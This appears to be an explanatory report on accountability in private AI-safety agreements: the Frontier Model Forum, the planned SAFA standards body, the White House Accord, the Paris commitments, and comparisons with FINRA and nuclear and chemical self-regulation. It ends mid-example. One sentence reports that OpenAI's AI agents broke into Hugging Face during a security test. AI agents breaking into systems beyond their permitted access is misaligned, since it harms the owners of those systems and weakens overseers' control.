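# How outsiders can scrutinise private agreements among AI developers on safety standards

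## What AI developers are agreeing in private

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, called xAI in some sources) are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each has its own safety policy, which covers, for example, the dangers it tests a model for and the results that would delay a release. In 2026 several of them began to negotiate common rules on these matters, partly among themselves and partly with the White House.

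OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), but no draft of the body's rules has appeared. Two weeks later President Trump and six companies signed a one-page safety accord, and in November a partly different group of companies signed a declaration in Paris. These arrangements are easy to confuse because their parties and promises overlap.

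In most cases the companies are negotiating a shared standard, meaning a rule, test or threshold that several developers agree to apply to their own models. The standard can be written in a contract between companies or in a political declaration. It can also come from a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry funds or runs to write rules for its members. Some of these bodies can punish members who break the rules, and some answer to a public supervisor.

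Three things can be mistaken for an agreement among developers. One is a promise that a company makes alone. In September, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), but it can change that promise without asking anyone. Another is a deal between one company and a government agency. A third is a text that contains values but hardly any rules. King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles for AI on 4 December 2026 in front of executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. The principles include shared responsibility for foreseeable harms, but their backers did not design them to shape future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). An executive's presence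 at a launch is also weaker evidence of a commitment than a signature.

### A ladder of cooperation

Agreements on safety differ most in how much freedom each company gives up. They can be ranked in five levels, from an exchange of warnings (the least restrictive) to a joint slowdown (the most restrictive). A single agreement may cover more than one level, and companies that start at a low level may later move to a higher one.

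The least restrictive agreements are to share threat information, and they leave companies free to build and sell what they like. A developer that discovers a way past its model's safeguards, or catches criminals using the model, warns the others, who then check their own systems for the same problem. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs one such exchange. In June 2026, a US executive order also directed federal agencies to create a clearinghouse that reviews and shares information on vulnerabilities, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

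Another kind of agreement sets common methods for measuring a dangerous capability, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, so that companies' results are comparable. It need not cover what to do about a bad result. The closest working example involves the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US Commerce Department office that tests models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that CAISI had agreements with Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI and had renegotiated older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each agreement is between one company and the government. Because the same office tests all five companies' models, it can still bring about common methods without a pact among the developers.

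Common incident reporting is more demanding, because a company must disclose its own failures. The parties have to decide what counts as an incident, how quickly a company must report it and who receives the report. In a prominent case in July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the software repository Hugging Face during a security test. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a US defence undersecretary, is now responsible for building a system through which developers would warn the government of breaches, hacks and successful attempts to get around safeguards. The law can also require reporting without any agreement among developers. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to a summary of work by the lawyer Jonathan Tam (Tam, in *United States*).

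Developers that agreed on common release thresholds would withhold any model that reached a certain measured level of danger until adequate safeguards were in place. This would affect their core business because it would determine when they could sell a product. No such agreement is publicly known. The nearest precedent is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 Seoul AI summit, in which each company promised to define its own thresholds. Two companies can therefore set very different thresholds and both keep the promise.

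In a pacing agreement, developers agree to slow or delay the building or release of more capable models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace in an essay of 12 September 2026 and set out a three-part plan. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all expressed support, but this falls well short of a pact. Musk's post consisted of three words of approval, and Hassabis wrote that the details still needed working through, while Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat. A company that slows down by itself has not made a pacing agreement either. A sign of one would be a condition under which one company holds back because, and for as long as, another does.

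At the upper steps, antitrust law, the law against agreements that restrain competition, also becomes a serious concern for the companies. That gives them a reason to describe an agreement as lower on the ladder than it is, so it is better to classify each arrangement by what the parties must do, not by its title.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The oldest of these arrangements dates from July 2023, when Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that works on the safety of frontier models. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. SpaceXAI and Nvidia, which signed the White House accord of 2026, were not among these six.

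In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about flaws that someone could exploit in a model or its safeguards, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause harm on a large scale. The last category is the most interesting for an outsider because a company that reports a dangerous new capability also shows its rivals something about how far its work has got, whereas a warning about a flaw helps them repair their own products.

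The Forum publishes technical reports and shorter briefs on subjects such as how to assess a model's capabilities, use outside assessors and build a company safety framework. These are useful evidence of what members regard as good practice, but members have not promised to follow them. The warnings stay among the members, and the public can read the Forum's description of the agreement but not the contract itself.

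### SAFA, the planned standards body

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) would go further. The idea dates from July 2026, when Hassabis proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful systems before release. He wrote that industry would probably provide most of the funding, because the body would need first-rate technical staff and a lot of computing power. He modelled it on the self-regulator of US brokerage firms.

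On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its sources were people familiar with the plan, and much of the later coverage repeats it, so many articles on SAFA may rest on a single report. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, noted that her own outlet had not verified the report. OpenAI's confirmation nine days earlier establishes that the talks were real but does not confirm the details of the design.

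*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese-language article on the financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives a more detailed account of the report and lists four functions under discussion. SAFA would support third-party testing of models before release, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, settle how companies carry out their existing voluntary safety promises, and accredit independent auditors. On the ladder, these functions cover common test methods and common incident reporting. SAFA would also write the benchmarks that determine which models need an evaluation, but those benchmarks would not determine which models can be released. Nothing in the reported design amounts to a pacing agreement.

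The companies had first wanted a body with federal oversight. The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the order stalled. 李 attributes this to public opposition from Zuckerberg and from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Stan attributes it to a lack of support inside the administration. Both may be right, since opponents outside the government often work through allies within it. The White House then reportedly told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to reach agreement within the industry before the government did anything further. If so, SAFA would exist partly because public officials asked for it, even though it would have no public supervisor.

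The working group had also begun to discuss candidates for chief executive, chair and other posts: Sriram Krishnan, a former AI policy adviser to Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state; and the investor David Friedberg. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded and runs the AI testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. These names are best read as a shortlist. ETV Bharat reported that the companies had already approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, but 李 cautioned that nobody had formally contacted some of the people on the list and that some might no longer be in the running.

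A good deal was still open in late September:

- Whether SAFA would test models itself. CAISI already does some of this work, but some in the working group doubted that it had the resources for increasingly complex models. They had not settled how the two bodies would divide the job.
- Who could join. The three sponsors had not fixed the terms of membership.
- Whom the standards would cover. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations. They could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough.
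- What SAFA could do to a company that ignored it. The reports set out no enforcement powers.

Who takes part was already in dispute. In September, the chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian developer, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs some rules but objected to who was writing them.

As of early December 2026, no launch announcement from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic had been found. SAFA remains a plan until one of them publishes a charter or SAFA files papers as a legal entity, and claims that it is already operating need a primary source.

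### The White House Accord

The Accord is easier to examine because it has a written text. Its full title is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. Meta accepted these shared commitments within weeks of Zuckerberg rejecting coordination across the industry.

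According to the National Law Review, the one-page Accord sets out four layers of control. A company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. The Accord mentions cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into technical systems in unintended ways. An internal team should then check that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should make the same check, and an independent committee of the board should oversee the reports from both.

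The companies could each adopt different controls, hire auditors with different methods and still honour the Accord. But they also promised to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Any shared standards would come out of those meetings, so this is the clause for outsiders to watch. The obvious questions are who attends, how often they meet and what they have settled so far.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, carries no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. The companies need not publish their audit reports. The signatories said that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" in time. Duball saw the signing as an indication that the United States would stick to self-regulation for the largest developers (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

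The Accord had a government host within days. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that on 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days from then, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run its working group on the Accord. The leaders warned developers that they would not tolerate late notification of incidents. But they did not discuss new laws or rules at their first official meeting, according to a White House account that Stan relayed.

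On 3 December, members of the task force met the signatories and set deadlines. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quoted a description of these as deadlines for four central goals of a nonbinding accord. According to the White House statement, as quoted by the Singapore news channel CNA, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and each "will aim" to have its independent board committee meet to review compliance.

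These dates give outsiders something to check, but the commitments differ in strength. The companies agreed to hire an auditor and committed to minimum standards, but the board meeting is only an aim. Only the process for internal controls comes with a promise to announce anything, so a company could hire its auditor on time without telling the public who the auditor is or what it may examine.

The phrase "minimum internal standards" could mean one minimum that all six companies share, or a minimum that each sets for itself. If the minimum is shared, whoever drafted it will have written a rule for much of the industry. If each company sets its own, the result will be six company policies due on the same date. The statement as reported does not make clear which is meant, and it is fair to ask every signatory before the end of January.

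### The Paris commitments

Governments hosted the other agreement of the autumn. On 9 November 2026, President Macron convened about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. The French presidency published the outcome as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), and the Dutch government put the full text online the next day as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026).

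The signatories agree to set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Developers also promise mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. The commitment on incident reports is weaker. The parties "recognize the value" of sharing information, including between AI companies, and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The text sets no shared limits on risk, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, so there is no common threshold for releasing models.

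Even the list of parties needs checking. The Dutch text names nine states and nine companies. Stanciuc counted six states and ten companies, the tenth being Sakana AI, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* gave the same totals. The declaration stayed open for signature, which could explain the extra states but not the missing company. The press accounts agree that Google, Meta, the United States and China had not signed.

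### The arrangements side by side

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Arrangement | Parties | Is a text public? | Does it bind? | Host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information-sharing agreement (2025) | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Only a description | Members signed it; its legal terms are not public | Frontier Model Forum |
| Pre-release testing agreements | The US government with Google, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, each separately | An official release describes them | Voluntary | CAISI, US Commerce Department |
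| SAFA (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic; wider membership undecided | No | Not yet; enforcement powers unknown | A working group of the three companies |
| The Accord (29 September 2026) | President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceXAI | Yes, one page | No | White House, through the Super Intelligence Force |
| Accord milestones (3 December 2026) | The six companies that signed the Accord | A White House statement | No | White House, through the Super Intelligence Force |
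| Paris commitments (9 November 2026) | Nine states and nine companies on the Dutch government's list | Yes, in full | A political pledge; enforcement unclear | French presidency |

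## Where accountability is missing in industry self-regulation

Legal force is only part of accountability. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a contract on safety tests, each could sue the others for breaking it, but a journalist or a legislator's aide might never learn about the breach. Outsiders also need to know who controls the rules at each stage, from the first draft to a dispute over a penalty.

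### A test of five questions

The test works for any self-regulatory organisation, and for looser arrangements such as the Accord.

1. Who writes the rules? Companies that write their own rules can leave out whatever would cost them most, so look for people who have a vote and do not work for a member.
2. Who can read them? Without the text, nobody outside can tell whether a company has broken it. A summary in a press release may omit the exceptions.
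3. Who checks compliance? It may be the company itself, an auditor that the company pays, the body's own inspectors or a public agency. It also matters who sees the findings.
4. Who can punish? A penalty deters a company only if it costs more than obeying the rule would. Expulsion from a club that nobody needs to join costs very little.
5. Who can appeal? A company that its rivals have punished or shut out needs someone independent to turn to. So do people outside the industry who think a rule is too weak, though private bodies rarely offer them anything.

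Outsiders can mark each answer as known, absent or undisclosed. An answer is known if a public document or a credible report gives it, absent if the evidence shows that nobody has the power in question, and undisclosed if outsiders cannot tell, perhaps because the founders have not decided. Outsiders can then ask the founders about the undisclosed answers and argue that somebody should create the missing powers. A known answer can still be a bad one, for example that only members can read the rules.

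For SAFA, most answers are undisclosed. Its three sponsors are the only parties known to write its rules, and Infobae's *Google, OpenAI y Anthropic crean un organismo para vigilar la seguridad* (2026) relayed the objection that the same companies would write the rules and undergo the evaluations. It also reported in late September that SAFA had no legal status. 李 cites a person involved in the work of the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier effort, who thought that a new organisation might not solve the problem because companies and policymakers sometimes create one in response to public concern.

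More is known about the Accord because its text is public. But as the National Law Review pointed out, it has no rules on outside auditors' qualifications, independence or testing methods. It also doesn't require the board committee to take any particular action when an auditor finds a serious problem. A company could hire a friendly consultant to answer a narrow question and still claim to have complied.

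The table compares both arrangements with three older bodies. FINRA regulates US brokerage firms, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects US nuclear plants, and Responsible Care is the chemical industry's safety and environmental programme.

| Body | Who writes the rules? | Who can read them? | Who checks compliance? | Who can punish? | Who can appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Known: FINRA, usually with a federal agency's approval | Known: anyone | Known: FINRA, under the agency's supervision | Known: FINRA and the agency | Known: a punished or excluded firm, to the agency |
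| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Known: the institute, which the utilities fund | Known: mainly members; plant ratings are confidential | Known: the institute's inspection teams | Known: peers and insurers apply pressure; a public regulator can close a plant | Absent for the public |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Known: the trade association | Known: anyone | Absent: companies assessed themselves | Absent in practice | Absent for the public |
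| SAFA as reported | Known so far: the three sponsors | Undisclosed | Undisclosed: SAFA plans to accredit auditors, but its own role is open | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| The Accord | Known for the one-page text; undisclosed for the standards that are to follow | Known for the one-page text; undisclosed for the standards that are to follow | Known: an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Absent | Absent |

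### FINRA and its public supervisor

Hassabis modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private self-regulator. FINRA forms one half of a system with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises the securities markets, and much of FINRA's accountability comes from the statutes that connect the two.

Most U.S. brokers must belong to FINRA. Under the U.S. Code, a broker's registration with the SEC takes effect only once the broker has joined a registered securities association, which in practice means FINRA. A broker that trades only on one exchange can join that exchange instead, and the SEC can grant exemptions. A firm that FINRA expels therefore usually loses its right to do business, so even a large firm has good reason to pay a fine.

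An association with that much power over its members could easily abuse it, so under the U.S. Code the SEC can register one only if its rules meet a long list of requirements. At least one director must represent investors and the companies that issue securities, and must have no tie to a broker. Any registered broker must be able to join, with limited exceptions. The association must have penalties ranging from censure to expulsion and a fair procedure for imposing them. Its rules may not fix commissions or restrict competition more than necessary.

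FINRA cannot change most of its rules alone. It often begins by publishing a proposal and inviting comments for one or two months. FINRA's *The “What to Expect” Webcast Series* told member firms that the organisation posts all comments on its website, and that it has dropped some proposals because of them. FINRA then files the proposed change with the SEC. What happens next is set out in the U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*:

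- The SEC publishes the proposal and invites comments from anyone, including people with no connection to the industry.
- Within 45 days of publication, or 90 if it extends the deadline, the SEC must approve the change, reject it or open proceedings to decide whether to reject it.
- If it opens proceedings, FINRA puts the usual limit for a decision at 240 days from publication. A change that the SEC fails to decide on in time counts as approved.

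A significant exception is that a change takes effect as soon as FINRA files it if FINRA classifies it as an interpretation of an existing rule, a fee or an administrative matter. The SEC can add other categories, and it has 60 days to suspend a change that has taken effect on filing. The SEC's web page *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* lists a recent example, a change to FINRA's rule on clearly erroneous trades. The change was already in force when the SEC issued notice of it on 20 November 2026, although the public still had 21 days to comment. So even in this system some comments arrive after the decision, but outsiders can at least find the file, read the text and see what others wrote.

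Appeals also go to the SEC. FINRA must notify it of every final penalty, and the firm then has 30 days to ask for a review. The SEC can uphold the penalty, cancel it, or reduce it if it is excessive. It can also hear appeals from firms that FINRA has refused to admit, and order FINRA to admit them. This power would matter a great deal in AI, where Cohere's chief executive has already called the leading developers a cartel. A developer that SAFA excluded would currently have no agency to appeal to.

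The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules after public notice, suspend its registration for up to a year or revoke it, and remove officers who, without good reason, fail to enforce the rules.

A private agreement cannot reproduce the parts of this system that depend on law. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic cannot bar a rival from selling a model because it has not joined SAFA. They also cannot require a federal agency to approve SAFA's rules or hear appeals against its decisions. They could try to make membership valuable in other ways, such as by persuading insurers or large customers to insist on it, but a company willing to lose that business could still stay out or leave.

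Much of the rest needs no statute. SAFA's founders could publish draft rules and the comments on them, give board votes to people from outside the industry, and admit any developer that meets published criteria. Members could agree by contract to pay fines and to let independent arbitrators settle disputes. If the founders claim FINRA as their model but leave these features out, outsiders can reasonably ask why.

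The Pacific Legal Foundation's *PLF Petition for FINRA Adjudication Removal* (2025) challenges FINRA's practice of judging disciplinary cases in-house. Compulsory membership makes that complaint more serious, since a firm that distrusts FINRA's hearings cannot resign and keep trading.

Relying on a public supervisor also creates a risk of political control. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, argued that since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House, and that a new AI regulator would too. He wrote that the US Treasury wants a FINRA for AI that reports to a Treasury official whom the president could dismiss at will. A federal supervisor could thus free a SAFA from the companies' control but put it under the president's.

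Gadinis prefers the way accountants solved the problem. In 1973 the profession set up a committee in London to write international accounting standards, and for about 25 years it was, in his words, "a club". The SEC then refused to recognise the standards unless the committee changed. In 2001 a new board took over. Its members worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has had a veto over who sits on the board, but no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

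This history shows that an industry can pay for a body without controlling it, and that a legislature doesn't have to create that body. But the accountants gave up control because a regulator had something they wanted. No public authority has that leverage over SAFA yet. California might gain it. Gadinis reports that the state began registering AI inspectors in September, and they will need a written standard to inspect against. If SAFA wanted them to use its standard, the state could set conditions.

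### The nuclear institute

The best case for self-regulation comes from American nuclear power. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, and the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations later that year. Joseph Rees explained in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that they took the institute seriously because every company's future depended on the least competent operator. Another bad accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them.

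The institute sends teams to inspect each plant, and the teams include experienced staff from other utilities. It rates the plants but does not publish the ratings. Rees described annual meetings where the utilities' chief executives learned, in front of one another, whose plants had done well or badly. Staff could be frank with the inspectors because their admissions would not become public, but a chief executive with a poor rating had to face the peers whose respect mattered most. The ratings also came to affect utilities' insurance premiums.

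Peer pressure did not always work. The institute criticised the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, for years without getting it to change. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the public regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute's pressure on the owner's board had little effect until that order, after which the company's top executives left. In Rees's account, the institute drew part of its power from the commission, because a utility that ignored its peers risked having the regulator close its plant.

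The commission also inspects plants itself and publishes its findings, so people who live near a reactor do not depend on the institute's confidential ratings to learn about its problems. The institute's secrecy is therefore much easier to accept than it would be in an industry where the private body held the only record. Whether AI developers should have a similar right to confidentiality is a separate question.

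As with the utilities, a disaster involving one frontier developer's model would probably lead to regulation of the others. But most utilities of that period served separate territories and lost little by teaching one another to run a plant well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell to the same customers, and sharing a safety lesson may also help a rival build a better model. No federal agency has the power over frontier models that the commission has over reactors, and CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements.

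### Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried self-regulation with much weaker checks. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American industry's main trade body, launched Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt the programme's principles and codes of practice, which covered matters such as pollution and worker safety. Members assessed their own progress and reported it to the association, which neither required an independent check nor expelled companies that fell short.

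In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the programme worked. They used data from 1987 to 1996 from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register of factory emissions, covering about 3,600 facilities belonging to some 1,500 firms. Most of these firms were not in the programme, so King and Lenox could compare members with other companies in the same industries.

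King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, because some are far more harmful than others. Since large factories pollute more than small ones, they also estimated how much a factory of a given size in a given industry would normally release, and measured how far each factory was above or below that level. They then used statistical models to test whether members improved faster than non-members once the programme had begun.

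Members did not improve faster than non-members, and in some of the statistical models they improved more slowly. Firms that polluted heavily for their industry were also more likely to be members. One explanation is that the programme's good reputation protected companies with poor records, which could benefit from it without making costly changes because nobody would check.

The study is limited because it relied on emissions figures that companies supplied themselves, and these figures cover pollution rather than the accidents that prompted the programme. Members and non-members may also have differed in ways the models did not account for. The association evidently saw a weakness in the programme too, because it later required certification by outside auditors.

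Responsible Care published its codes while the nuclear institute kept its ratings secret, yet the institute has the better reputation for changing its members' behaviour. Two industries are too few to be conclusive, and the institute's effect is hard to separate from the regulator's. But the contrast suggests that publishing rules achieves little if nobody can inspect members and punish violations. As reported, SAFA would fall somewhere between the two, because it would have accredited auditors, which Responsible Care lacked in the 1990s, but no regulator with the power to shut anything down.

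### Did AI companies keep their 2023 promises?

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more had joined by July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 on what they had published by the end of 2024.

The commitments were too vague to score as written. The researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on wording from the original text, and set criteria for a yes. A company received a point if its own publications showed that it had met the criteria. Leaks, news reports and outside analysis did not count. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed in 363 of 480 cases, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. The disagreements reflect how loosely the White House and the companies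 had worded the promises.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, at 13.3%. The companies did worst on the security of model weights. These are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals them has the model. The study gives the average for this commitment as 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results, and it is the weakest category on either figure. The difference matches an inconsistency in Palantir's score for weight security, which is zero in the text and full marks in the score table.

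Anthropic's result shows how the scoring works.

| Commitment | Points | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models by attacking them | 3 of 3 | Evidence for all indicators |
| Sharing information on risks | 4 of 4 | Evidence for all indicators |
| Security of model weights | 2 of 3 | No clear statement that only staff who need the weights can reach them |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 of 2 | Evidence for all indicators |
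| Marking AI-made audio and images | 4 of 4 | Awarded by default, because Anthropic made no such models |
| Public reporting | 7 of 7 | Evidence for all indicators |
| Research on risks to society | 2 of 4 | No evidence on advancing privacy or on empowering its trust and safety team |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 0 of 3 | No sufficient evidence |
| Total | 24 of 30 | 24 ÷ 30 = 80% |

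Without the four default points, Anthropic would score 20 out of 26, or 77%. The scoring also gives public reporting seven of the 30 points and rewards for reporting flaws only two, so a company gains more by publishing detailed documents about its models than by paying outsiders to find problems.

A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence, so Anthropic's six missing points do not show that it broke six promises. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish such evidence. Anthropic's policy described tools for managing access, but it lost the point because it did not specify that these tools restricted access to the weights, though they may well have. A company may also have good reason to keep quiet about how it guards its weights, and it may not be free to disclose what it has told a government or another company.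 Some documents were also hard to find.

Public reporting is different because companies promised to publish, so a company's failure to report its main model's limitations is evidence that it broke its word. The average score for this commitment was 64%. Even OpenAI missed two of the seven points, which were for reporting its model's limitations and suitable uses. Before accusing a company, it is worth checking that the commitments applied to the model, since they covered only models more powerful than those already available.

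A point does not prove good conduct either. All 16 companies received one for joining a forum on safety standards because they all belonged to a government-run consortium. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers also rejected some of the companies' claims about themselves. Meta had cited its public documents as proof that it shared information on risks, but the researchers gave points for this only when a company shared information that was not already public.

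The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, with an average of 74.4% against 40.7% for the rest. The Forum's guidance may have helped, but its members are also among the largest developers, with the most staff to write reports, and all six were in the first group to sign. King and Lenox could follow factories over several years and compare them with outsiders, but Wang and colleagues had only a single snapshot of what companies disclosed, so they could not determine whether the promises changed anyone's behaviour.

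They recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to each company's role and publicly verifiable, for example through a report six months after signing. The Accord does poorly on all three. It does not define what counts as an adequate audit, and its requirements are the same for Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, as for OpenAI. It also lets the companies keep the auditors' reports private.

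The 2024 scores are too old to show how the companies behave now, and they do not cover SpaceXAI. But the researchers published their search scripts and sources for reuse, and the same method would work for the Accord once its first deadlines pass on 31 December 2026. Indicators could include whether a company has announced its process for putting internal controls in place, named its auditor and the members of its board committee, and said what the auditor may examine. The companies promised to announce the process, so failing to announce it would count as a breach. If a company does not name its auditor, the fair entry is "undisclosed", followed by a request for the name.

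## Deciding what must be public and what may stay confidential

If a campaigner asks Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to publish everything about SAFA, the companies can easily refuse, because some of it would help criminals. A request to publish particular documents at particular times is harder to turn down, since the companies have to explain what harm each document would do. Some of their reasons for secrecy are good, but few justify withholding a whole agreement.

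### The case for closed talks

Candour is the most familiar reason for confidentiality. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) quotes Alan Greenspan, who chaired the US Federal Reserve, defending closed meetings to Congress in 1993. His colleagues often tested new ideas on one another and rejected many of them, and he feared that publication would leave only "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Trade negotiators make a similar argument. It is a fair argument for safety talks too, because an engineer will more readily admit that a safeguard failed if the admission won't appear in a newspaper. But the need for candour only justifies keeping the discussion confidential, not hiding who attended, who paid or what they agreed.

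Negotiators also need room to change their minds. A company that has publicly ruled out delaying a release will find it embarrassing to accept a delay a month later. This justifies keeping opening positions and rough drafts private while the companies are bargaining, but it doesn't justify hiding a draft they are ready to adopt, because by then they have settled their positions.

A stronger reason for confidentiality is that some technical details are dangerous to publish, and they may always be. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may contain the knowledge it is meant to keep from attackers. But the companies don't have to reveal that knowledge to say that they test for biological risk, what result would stop a release and who makes the decision.

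Details of a security weakness usually need to stay confidential only until it is fixed. If Anthropic finds a way past the safeguards on its model, publishing the method before the fix would put users at risk, but publishing it afterwards would help other developers. Models that people have already downloaded are an exception, because the developer can't fix those copies. The rule requiring companies to report such weaknesses can be public from the start, because it doesn't reveal any of them.

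Trade secrets include training methods, unreleased products and the amount of computing power behind a model. A company may have to show some of these to an auditor, and it can reasonably expect the auditor to keep them confidential. Public records laws often exempt them from disclosure too. The case for confidentiality is much weaker for a shared standard. Once OpenAI has agreed a rule with Google and Anthropic, its closest rivals know the rule, so secrecy mainly keeps it from smaller competitors and the public.

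### What happens when negotiators have an audience

Stasavage (2004), *Open-door or closed-door?*, used game theory to examine whether openness makes negotiations worse, comparing talks that a negotiator's constituents can watch with talks that they can't. In the model, the constituents are unsure whether the negotiator represents their interests. In public, the negotiator can prove loyalty by refusing to compromise, even where a compromise would serve the constituents well, so the talks are more likely to fail. In private, the negotiator has less to gain from posturing, but the constituents find it harder to hold the negotiator to account. Stasavage found support for the model in eighteenth-century disputes over whether parliaments should debate in public, and in a more recent dispute over the EU's Council of Ministers.

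Negotiators may also posture to look competent. *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At* models negotiators who differ in how well they can judge what the other side will accept, and the people they represent don't know how skilled they are. When talks are public, less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively to seem skilled. An OpenAI negotiator could feel both pressures, from investors who fear a costly rule and from employees who want a strict one.

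In the *Open Covenants* model, the people being represented learn the outcome even when the negotiations are private. The model therefore gives a reason to bargain in private, but no reason to keep the resulting agreement secret.

Private bargaining can also harm people outside the negotiations. Governments in a dispute at the World Trade Organization first try to settle it in private consultations. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy*, a study of trade in the products under dispute, accepts that governments settle more easily in private but argues that privacy also lets them make deals at other countries' expense. SAFA carries a similar risk. According to 李, some people in the industry worry that it could become a barrier to entry and that developers of open models in particular would struggle to take part in writing the standards. Those developers need to see a draft before the sponsors adopt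 it.

### Actions and consequences

Even an expert with nothing to negotiate may behave worse when observed. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) models an expert who wants a good reputation and a client who can learn what the expert decided and how the decision turned out. Prat showed that the client benefits from learning the outcome but can be harmed by also seeing the decision.

His numerical example can be retold as a safety review. Half of all models are dangerous, and half of all reviewers are good, but reviewers don't know which kind they are. A good reviewer's evidence always reveals a dangerous model, but is no better than a coin toss when the model is safe. A bad reviewer's evidence is a coin toss in either case.

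Suppose the client expects reviewers to follow their evidence and can see each verdict. The client then draws these conclusions once the truth about the model is known:

| Verdict | Truth | Chance that the reviewer is good |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Dangerous | 2/3 |
| Dangerous | Safe | 1/2 |
| Safe | Dangerous | 0 |
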